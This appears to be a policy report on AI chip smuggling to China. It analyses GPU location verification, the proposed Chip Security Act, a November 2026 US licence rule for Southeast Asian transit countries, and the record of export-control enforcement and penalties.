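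The total of 100,000 GPUs is small, since Megaspeed alone imported more. Until November, customers chose whether to install the tool, and those who did were presumably not smugglers. The new requirement could change this for a neocloud like Megaspeed. It does not apply to a reseller such as Earthmade or a trading company such as Hao Global, since neither rents out chips, and it may not have applied to Company-1 in the Super Micro case. Nvidia will probably find it easier to require the tool of its direct customers than of those who buy through several resellers.

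Honest firms may welcome the requirement if it makes sales easier. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped its customers get approval.

Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the servers that time the replies. A company that earns billions from its foreign customers has some reason to accept a weak explanation for missing GPUs. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks and the reporting system.

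### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a law that would no longer leave the decision to Nvidia. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Republicans and Democrats in the House introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). That July the White House also called for the government to explore using location verification.

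A US rule had already mentioned the method before the bill. As rebuilding.tech notes, BIS had offered one type of authorisation on condition that the holder could verify that its chips had not left the country, and had named signal delay as a possible means. That authorisation was part of the worldwide licence rule that BIS dropped in 2025.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that go to or move within foreign countries within a year of enactment. The first version of the bill set a deadline of 180 days. The mechanism should allow reliable verification of whether a product has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable".

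Under the bill, the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department would decide which ones to accept. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, assurances from companies and signals from the chips themselves. A system of landmarks would therefore satisfy the bill, but a much weaker measure might too. If the department accepted a company's written assurance, the bill would add another statement to a process that already relies on too many.

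Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random. This is a serious weakness. The brokers who prepared replicas for the inspection in December 2025 had at least a day's notice, and an audit on a fixed date would give a smuggler months to prepare.

Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) summarises both. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Rehman wrote on 18 November that the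 final text of the defence bill was due in December, so the Chip Security Act was still a proposal and its wording could change.

*The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, criticizes this route for inhibiting debate. The criticism has some merit, since a member of Congress who dislikes the chip provisions would have to vote against the whole defence bill. But the committee vote was unanimous, so a separate debate might not have ended differently.

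### Feasibility and lost trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and other industry groups asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements and to review technical feasibility first. In March 2026 it called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him otherwise. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions about the measures was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that they never put it in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody has published a second account of the conversations. His story is still easy to believe, because Nvidia has been offering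 a tool that estimates a chip's country from signal delay.

Feasibility is therefore no longer a good general objection, at least for new chips in data centres with an internet connection. It is a stronger objection for older chips, whose owners would have to install an update, and for "air-gapped" sites, which keep their computers off the internet for security. The bill's supporters say that such sites could use audits instead. This is reasonable, but a dishonest buyer could then explain unresponsive chips by claiming that they are at an air-gapped site.

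R Street argues that the system would create two new targets for hackers. One is the protected area of the chip that holds the key, which would need a new path to the outside world. The other is the network of landmarks. R Street adds that CSET favoured a firmware update as a compromise, because software alone is less secure and new hardware would not help with chips already in use.

R Street worries more about attacks on the chips, because a flaw in their firmware could expose customers' data. The implementation plan reduces this risk by having an ordinary processor handle network communication, so the GPU only has to sign messages. New code can still contain mistakes, and a mistake in firmware for millions of chips would be serious. An attack on the landmarks would do less damage, because they store delay measurements and identities but none of the data on the chips. But it could cause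 false alarms and stop honest owners from proving where their chips are.

The industry also fears that foreign buyers will lose trust in American chips and turn to competitors such as Huawei. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor, told Marketplace (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI. The fear has some basis, since China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia in 2025 about whether its products contained backdoors (hidden means of access) that could serve the United States. Nvidia denied that they did, and according to The Decoder, software experts say that location verification is possible without compromising a chip's security.

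Supporters of the bill reply that a landmark collects very little information. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the system would not reveal what a customer was doing with the chip, or even exactly where it was. The bill also states that it should not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which would disable a chip remotely or outside a permitted area. *The Chip Security Act* from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes this clause in response to Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

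The supporters are right about the text of the bill, but their position is weaker on what might come next, which a foreign customer will also consider. IAPS discussed disabling chips whose location nobody can verify, and the implementation plan suggests that chips could slow down or stop after failed checks. Foster himself intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. A buyer in Jakarta or Riyadh could reasonably suspect that a harmless location check is a step towards letting the United States switch off their chips.

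It is hard to say how many sales Nvidia would lose. Buyers already depend on the company for drivers and firmware, so those who distrust it face greater risks than a timing signal, and few sellers can offer an equivalent chip. IAPS and AI Frontiers both argue that location verification could help sales. If Washington could verify where chips were, it would have less need for broad licence requirements, and Nvidia could sell more easily to countries that BIS considers risky. Nvidia may have come to agree, since it now requires neoclouds abroad to use roughly the kind of location verification that its trade association calls untested.

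### What silence would have revealed

A chip can respond to a landmark only once it is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore gives little visibility during shipping and storage, when most of the known diversions happened. For this stage, US authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers can work for a shipment that someone already suspects.

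A smuggled chip would not normally report from China either, because its new owner has no reason to let it contact a landmark. The missing report would signal a problem only if somebody has a record that the chip exists, knows where it should be and expects it to report by a certain date. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. CNAS (2025) had already proposed that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership. CSET wants a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to remain responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales.

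Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as repairs, storage or a network failure. Smuggling should look different because it removes whole batches. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year. At that rate, an operator with 16,000 chips would replace about 72 a year. The servers that allegedly went to China through Company-1 in spring 2025 would have held about 16,000 chips, and none would have responded from South-East Asia. A gap that large would be obvious even if the system were often wrong about individual chips.

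Sun and another broker could move serial numbers from box to box, but Company-1's replicas had no keys and would have immediately failed a signing challenge. An auditor in August 2025 could have exposed the scheme by asking the company to start any ten servers and having each one sign a number, without measuring any distances.

A rule requiring chips to report within 30 days of delivery would have done little to stop the spring 2025 shipments. The servers allegedly moved in about three weeks, so most of the deadlines would have passed after the last shipment had gone. The rule would have been more useful for Company-1's other orders, which were spread over roughly two years. Had it been in force from the start, Super Micro and BIS could have noticed by early 2024 that the first servers were missing.

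Someone would also have had to act on the alert. If it had gone only to Super Micro, Liaw and Chang might have got around it, as they allegedly did with the compliance team's holds. This is a strong reason to send the readings to BIS or an independent body as well.

The Houston case shows why a registry would have to include domestic sales. Hsu's first boards shipped in November 2024, and a 30-day deadline would have expired by the end of December, so Lenovo could have known that the first chips were missing when it took his deposit on the second order in January. But Hsu had told Lenovo that the first customer was in the United States. The Chip Security Act concerns products that go abroad, so nobody would have expected a report from those boards.

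The relabelled GPUs in New Jersey would still have had their keys despite the SANDKYAN stickers. The keys would have helped an officer confirm the contents of an opened box, but a landmark could not have located the GPUs because they were on pallets with no power.

The dispute over Megaspeed concerned the total number of chips. With this system and a registry, Nvidia could have identified each of the roughly 50,000 missing chips and asked each one for a signed reply within a week. Chips in storage could have passed this test once somebody plugged them in.

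The response to a failed test matters more than the precision of the clock. A company that only has to send an explanation can send a false one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send particular GPUs, chosen at random by serial number, to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. This would also work at air-gapped sites. A seller could refuse further orders until the buyer produced the missing chips, which would cost a large buyer more than most fines.

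Losing future orders will not deter a front company that expects to close soon. Its owners could buy one batch, let the chips stop reporting and start again under another name. Sellers could limit this by keeping first deliveries to new customers small and sending the rest only after the first chips have reported from the declared site. This would slow deliveries to honest buyers and be harder to apply to sales through resellers.

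The method misses the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, and it also doesn't detect chips that stay where they should be but serve the wrong customer. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. In either case, the GPU would respond to a landmark in Singapore within a few milliseconds.

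## The November 2026 licence rule for five transit countries

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent a GPU in Singapore, and an ordinary Singaporean company could buy one without a US licence. BIS changed both with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also tightened the foundry presumption. The rule took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

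### Who needs a licence now

Anyone who sends advanced AI chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the buyer is American. The requirement also covers sales inside these countries, such as a Malaysian reseller's sale to a data centre in Johor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Four appear as transit countries in the cases from Tampa to Keelung, but Brazil appears in none of them, so BIS may know of diversion there that it has not made public.

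The exception covers buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale to BIS. Google has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Google could keep receiving servers there without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

A smuggler could falsely claim to qualify for this exception, much as Hsu told Lenovo that his first customer was in the United States. The reports will at least give BIS a list of sales to check.

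The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the rule after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status for the country in the US export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on its blacklist, the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them.

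"Tolerate" is a vague standard, and the department will decide what meets it. But the threat is aimed at the right governments, because only their officers could have opened the unmarked boxes in which Super Micro's servers left Southeast Asia. Those governments now have their own reason to order such searches.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide licence rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. The rule also controlled the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Its text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS abandoned it.

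Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had also absorbed the older condition on buyers headquartered in China. That is probably why exporters asked BIS whether the condition still applied.

The November rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts remain, an exception for companies that handle the chips during manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the rule by which BIS claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS also restored the licence requirements for countries on its older lists, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, and added the five transit countries.

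### Renting chips abroad

Renting was lawful because BIS had long held that selling computing power is not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore train a model on H100s in Malaysia. Megaspeed sold this kind of service.

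BIS has kept most of that position and now regulates the chips that the data centre uses. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such customers later, the owner, the operator or whoever transfers the chips must obtain a licence.

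The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores roughly 15,800 under the BIS formula, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, which would cost around $24 million at the prices in the Super Micro case. For the newer B200, the limit is about 300 chips. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites.

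BIS will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the start of the rule, to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS had told data centres they could keep using chips that had reached them without the necessary licence. Operators who relied on that guidance and on the older opinions may feel BIS has changed the terms. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

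BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users, because it does not think they pose the same security threat. The limits of this exemption could be hard to enforce, since a GPU that ranks videos can later help train a language model, and the operator may have only the customer's description of the work.

### Will closing rentals increase smuggling?

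Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips will want replacements, and some will probably turn to smugglers. Demand for smuggled chips also rose in 2025 when Washington restricted the H20, according to Epoch AI. Lawful substitutes are scarce because Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and Huawei depends partly on its stock of dies from TSMC.

The possible size of this shift can be estimated very roughly. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply about 660,000 smuggled H100e and about 1.1 million H100e that China imported legally or made itself. If both are right, China rents something like 350,000 H100e, but the two sources may define capacity differently, so the true number could easily be half or double that. If a quarter of the demand for rented chips moved to smugglers, they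 would have to bring in about 90,000 more H100e, compared with the 480,000 that Epoch estimates for 2025.

But smugglers will also find it harder to buy chips, because most of their usual transit countries now require licences. Higher demand and scarcer supply should both raise the black-market price, but the number of smuggled chips could rise or fall. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 is an imperfect precedent, because it removed a lawful product without doing much to close the smuggling routes.

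The rule's effect also depends on who rents the chips. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand. A large developer needs thousands of chips in one place, which few smugglers can supply, and may have foreign business that a US blacklisting would endanger. Such a company would more likely apply for a licence, rent less than the threshold or press Beijing to let in H200s than buy smuggled chips. Smaller laboratories and military institutes need fewer chips and have less to lose, and the purchases that C4ADS found show that some already buy restricted ones.

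Another likely result is more lying about who the renter is. A Chinese company could rent through a front company, which neither customs nor a landmark server would detect. The rule therefore requires data centres to examine who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. A data centre operator has more chances than a seller of servers to notice that a start-up in Singapore is run from Shenzhen, because it receives payments from the customer every month and can see where the network traffic goes.

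### How much a licence adds

Before 19 November, a false statement about a Malaysian buyer usually went only to the seller, whose staff wanted the sale. Now the same statement must go to the government before shipment, with a purchase order attached. BIS can investigate the company, visit the site or refuse the licence. If the buyer gets a licence by lying, prosecutors can use the written false statement to a US agency as evidence.

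Under the new rule, Company-1 in the Super Micro case would have needed a licence for its first order, and BIS would have seen each request for hundreds of servers. The company could have sent BIS the false leases that Chang allegedly helped to prepare for Super Micro, but Liaw could not have lifted a BIS hold. The rule would also have covered Earthmade's sales to Malaysia and Singapore, and Hsu's second order, which he said was for a company in Thailand. It would not have covered his first order, the relabelled GPUs declared for Canada, or the Keelung servers, whose declared users were in Taiwan.

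A reviewer who only reads the application is in much the same position as the Ukrainian officials who licensed weapons for Burkina Faso. Licensing is most useful if BIS visits unfamiliar buyers before approving them and checks that their earlier servers are running before approving more. Both steps take staff, which is a problem for an agency with a small budget, and slow reviews would hurt honest buyers.

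The US government's own commitment is also uncertain. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. (A recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If decisions about chips depend on relations with Beijing, BIS may hesitate to refuse licences or add countries to the rule shortly before a summit.

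### Other transit countries

Smugglers will probably respond to the rule by moving their routes to countries it doesn't cover, judging by what followed earlier controls. The October 2022 controls centred on China, and a year later BIS extended them to more products and countries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023). The largest known schemes of 2023 to 2025 then ran through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where most buyers still needed no licence. This suggests that the controls displaced smuggling but doesn't prove it, because Singapore and Malaysia were already trading hubs, and ALX Solutions, the Los Angeles company, allegedly set up its business after the first controls but before the second.

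Several countries that could replace these five as transit points are already in use. The Keelung servers allegedly passed through Japan as well as Indonesia, Liaw allegedly used a Japanese company to order for Megaspeed, and C4ADS found restricted chips that went through India. None of the new licence requirements names Japan, India or Taiwan. All three have large electronics or data centre industries, so a large order from any of them would not look unusual. Smaller countries with few data centres would be worse cover, because an order for a thousand servers would raise doubts about how they would be powered.

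BIS can respond to new routes by adding countries, but probably not fast enough. After the 2022 sanctions on Russia, new routes through Central Asia and the Caucasus appeared within two to four months. The Company-1 scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and the licence requirement for Southeast Asia came three years later. Moving a route still takes effort, since smugglers need new companies, bank accounts and warehouses, and anyone new they involve might talk.

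### Singapore, Malaysia and the industry

Singapore's ministries responded that they were studying the measure and asking the United States how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They also said they did not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the US rules and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants and "cannot simply accuse" anyone (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A deputy minister said Malaysia would review chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments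 for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

On 1 December Johari asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, because his officials lacked proper records (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). The request is reasonable because Malaysian import entries do not show which machines are AI servers, while US export filings and the new licence applications do. Sharing these records would be an easy first step if BIS wants Malaysia to stop diversion, although they list only the declared buyer.

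Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia accepted a US condition on chips that American companies make there, but would not agree to similar limits on Chinese or other investors. His statement concerned chips leaving Malaysian factories, so it does not show how hard Malaysia will work to keep imported GPUs in the country.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts told Reuters that closer scrutiny could slow this growth. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for guidance and support for companies. Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects on many industries and suggests that companies use the comment period to challenge the computing threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites.

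The best argument for licensing by country is that it lets BIS, a small agency, focus on the places where most of the known diversion happened, while the Diffusion Rule would have spread its attention over the world. But a Malaysian company with a clean record now faces a review that a new company in Japan does not. Licensing by buyer would be fairer and harder to evade by moving to another country, but BIS would have to investigate many more companies. For now, country licensing seems worth having if BIS updates the list quickly and gives easier terms to buyers who let it verify their chips.

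Congress could put some of this into law, which would make it harder for a president to trade away than a BIS rule. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chip sales to China. Like the exception for American buyers, it would also let trusted US companies send chips to countries outside the restricted groups without individual licences. In November it was one of three chip measures that lawmakers might add to the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws* (2026).

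## Inspections and prosecutions: what enforcement has achieved

The November licence rule will work only if BIS has enough people to read the applications and visit the buyers. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded posts rose only from 403 to 585, and that BIS had no long-term staffing plan. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres 2026) puts the fiscal 2026 budget at $235 million. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg) reports that the administration asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

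Most of the increase would go to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to a House committee, BIS head Kessler (2026) asked for the enforcement unit to grow from 299 posts and $122 million to 669 posts and $301 million. The number of officers abroad would rise from 25 to 65. In mid-2025 there were only 12, in ten cities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Of the five countries that the new rule covers, only Singapore had an officer. BIS's field agents handled 23 cases each on average, against 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work.

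Licensing has also slowed. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a July 2026 letter that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS's figure for 2024 is 60 days, so nearly all of the slowdown came before the current administration took office. Still, the new rule adds applications to a process that is already slow.

### End-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from about 1,440 the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers abroad carried out about 88% of the checks, so if there were 12 officers all year, each made about 135, or more than one every two working days. At that pace, an officer can find a building and look at some boxes but has little time to start up a sample of servers.

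The annual report does not give the number of checks that found a problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives results for 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officers rated 38 "unfavourable", meaning they saw signs of a violation. They could not complete another 94, for example because they could not find the company or it would not let them in. Together these were about 20% of the checks. The equivalent share for the State Department's checks on arms buyers was under a third in fiscal 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

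As with the arms checks, the 20% applies only to buyers who looked risky. It could also understate the problem among them, since inspectors may give a favourable rating to a warehouse of replicas.

The auditors were more critical of how BIS chose its targets and followed up. Its specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed either did not know about BIS's guide to picking high-risk shipments or did not use it. BIS never put 15 of the companies from the 94 incomplete checks on its internal watch list, and it took nearly two years to add one other.

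A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered visits in China and Hong Kong. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for a check after delivery. That is about one in 14,600, which is less alarming than it looks because most exports are harmless. The open cases are a worse sign. Of the 642, 99 were still open, some after more than four years, and 23 checks had never been carried out. BIS's managers learned this from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations, which concern supervision.

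The checks cover everything that BIS controls, from firearms to machine tools. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, or about 74 for every check BIS made worldwide in fiscal 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled into China in 2025 is about 150 per check. One visit can cover a building with thousands of chips, so these ratios overstate how hard the chips are to check. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, and BIS could visit each of them twice a year with about 13% of its current checks. It would still have to find the warehouses and shell companies that don't appear on any list of data centres.

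### How the chip cases have gone

Prosecutors have charged eleven people since November 2025 in four cases worth about $974 million, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). That total is a poor guide to how much reached China because it combines payments received with the value of orders. It counts the $3.89 million that the Tampa defendants received by wire and the full $160 million of Hao Global's orders, though Hsu paid for only a third of them.

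The table covers the American cases. The delay runs from the first known or alleged shipment to the first charge or plea.

| Case | First shipment | Charge or plea | Delay in months | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | November 2024 | October 2025 | 11 | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty; $31 million of goods detained |
| Tampa | October 2024 at the earliest | November 2025 | Up to 13 | Four people charged; agents stopped two of four exports |
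| Los Angeles | Late 2022 at the earliest | August 2025 | Up to 34 | Two people charged |
| Super Micro | About October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 | Sun pleaded guilty, with sentencing in September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Thai buyer | None, by Nvidia's account | March 2026 | About 33 from the first planning | Three people charged |
| Earthmade | 2023 or early 2024 | October 2026 | At least 33 | Lui arrested |

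Lui faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted (Uko 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). In the Super Micro case, two accounts at a Taiwanese bank are frozen, according to EconoTimes. Its review of five cases with 14 defendants found guilty pleas, judgments and one decision that excluded key evidence, but it does not name the case with that decision or give any prison terms.

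Losing evidence would hurt some of these cases more than others. In the Houston case, agents hold the relabelled GPUs, which prosecutors can show to a jury. When the goods matched their paperwork and only the named buyer was false, prosecutors have to prove what the seller knew, mostly from messages and payment records. If a judge excluded the messages, prosecutors might have little evidence left.

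The chip cases have moved quickly by BIS's standards. The bureau generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, and it had closed only 7 of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened in fiscal 2022 and 2023. But 29 months is a long delay in the life of an AI chip. An H100 that reached China in late 2023 could have run for more than two years before prosecutors charged anyone, and a conviction in New York doesn't recover it. Stopping goods in transit, as agents did in Atlanta and New Jersey, achieves more per chip than any criminal sentence.

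### What companies have paid

BIS cases brought in about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, similarly says in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* that his unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties and $81 million in forfeitures.

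That year was unusual because one company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. In fiscal 2024 the unit had a budget of $86 million and imposed about $11 million in civil and criminal fines. Revenue is also a doubtful goal, because it gives agents a reason to pursue American companies with large bank balances rather than brokers in Shenzhen who are unlikely to pay.

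The size of a corporate penalty means little without the sales behind it:

| Company | Sales in question | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 (hard drives for Huawei) | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.3 |
| Cadence, 2025 (chip design tools for a Chinese military university) | About $45 million | $95 million civil, over $140 million with the criminal case | 2 to 3 |
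| Applied Materials, 2026 (chip factory equipment for SMIC) | About $126 million | $252 million | 2 |

Seagate's fine was the largest stand-alone civil penalty that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had ever imposed, according to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*. It was also by far the lightest of the three relative to sales. Seagate had kept supplying Huawei after its two main competitors stopped. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the drives, so Seagate lost money on the business. But a company that thought it had less than a 50% chance of being caught could still have expected to profit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that BIS's fines had not been strong enough to compel better compliance. The Cadence and Applied Materials penalties suggest that this has changed, though neither case involved AI chips.

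### Does smuggling pay?

A simple sum gives a rough idea of whether the penalties deter smugglers. Smuggling a server pays, on average, if

G > p × F

where G is the profit on the server, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of the penalty. At about $250,000 a server and the resale prices that Epoch AI reports, the profit is $125,000 to $250,000, before freight and other costs. For p, the table uses Epoch's range for the share of smuggling that comes to light. For F, the low value is a fine as light as Seagate's, relative to sales, and the high one is the legal maximum of twice the value of the sale.

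| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per server (G) | $125,000 | $175,000 | $250,000 |
| Chance of a penalty (p) | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Penalty per server (F) | $70,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | $7,000 | $62,500 | $300,000 |

With the middle values, the profit is almost three times the expected penalty. Even if BIS always imposed the maximum penalty, it would need a 35% chance of catching the smuggler and collecting the money to cancel out a profit of $175,000. The real chance is probably well below 25%, because smuggling often goes unpunished even after it is discovered. For example, Epoch counted Megaspeed's missing chips, but prosecutors have not charged the company.

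Peters thinks the maximum penalty is too low. It is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is higher, while the law on arms exports allows up to $1.2 million per violation. Raising the flat amount would matter most for small shipments, because a shipment of a hundred servers may count as a single violation, and twice its value is already $50 million.

This calculation leaves out prison, which may frighten people more than fines do. BIS's investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment in fiscal 2025, an average of 41 months. Some of those cases involved drugs or guns, so the average for chip smugglers could be quite different. An organiser who hoped to keep $10 million and faced a 25% risk of 41 months in prison would have to regard that sentence as worse than losing $40 million for the threat to outweigh the money. Most people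 fear prison more than this arithmetic implies, but the threat does little to deter someone who stays in China.

The same calculation gives a very different result for a server builder. Super Micro keeps roughly a tenth of the price of its servers as gross profit, or about $25,000 on a $250,000 machine, because it sells at the ordinary price and the smugglers collect the premium. A 5% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to offset that profit. Penalties should therefore deter established sellers from taking doubtful orders much more than they deter the people who place them. Salespeople may still be willing to take these orders, since they can receive a commission or a share of the premium while the company pays the fine.

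### Testing machines instead of reading labels

Raising the chance of detection would help more than raising fines that smugglers rarely pay. Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that could start within about a year and rated each for effectiveness and how much access it needs. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on trials. The last column of the table gives each check's main weakness.

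| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | High | Takes staff and travel |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Some, during set-up | Synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Some | The host's staff hold the camera |
| Random return request | High | Some | Needs a registry of chips |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Low | Hidden owners |
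| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Low | Sellers may leave out a customer |
| Audits of rented computing | Medium | Some | Customers can use several providers |

The main change to on-site inspections since the replicas of 2025 would be to test the equipment. Inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers, look for signs that someone had moved the stickers, and make sure that the machines work. The strongest test is the signing challenge, which the replicas would have failed. The company would also submit the names and credentials of everyone accompanying the inspectors, which might have exposed the broker who posed as a law firm's assistant.

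This plan partly undermines itself because the company would have to send a floor plan, an inventory and a list of representatives before the visit, which would alert it to the visit. BIS could avoid this by requiring every buyer to keep these documents up to date, so that a request for them would not reveal an upcoming visit.

Inspections cost little compared with what they protect. BIS's 2026 plan set aside about $19 million for enforcement abroad by 30 officers, or roughly $650,000 per officer. At 135 checks per officer a year, each check costs about $5,000. A visit that tests machines needs a technician and more time, but even at five times the cost, two visits a year to all 117 Malaysian projects would cost about $6 million, the price of two dozen servers.

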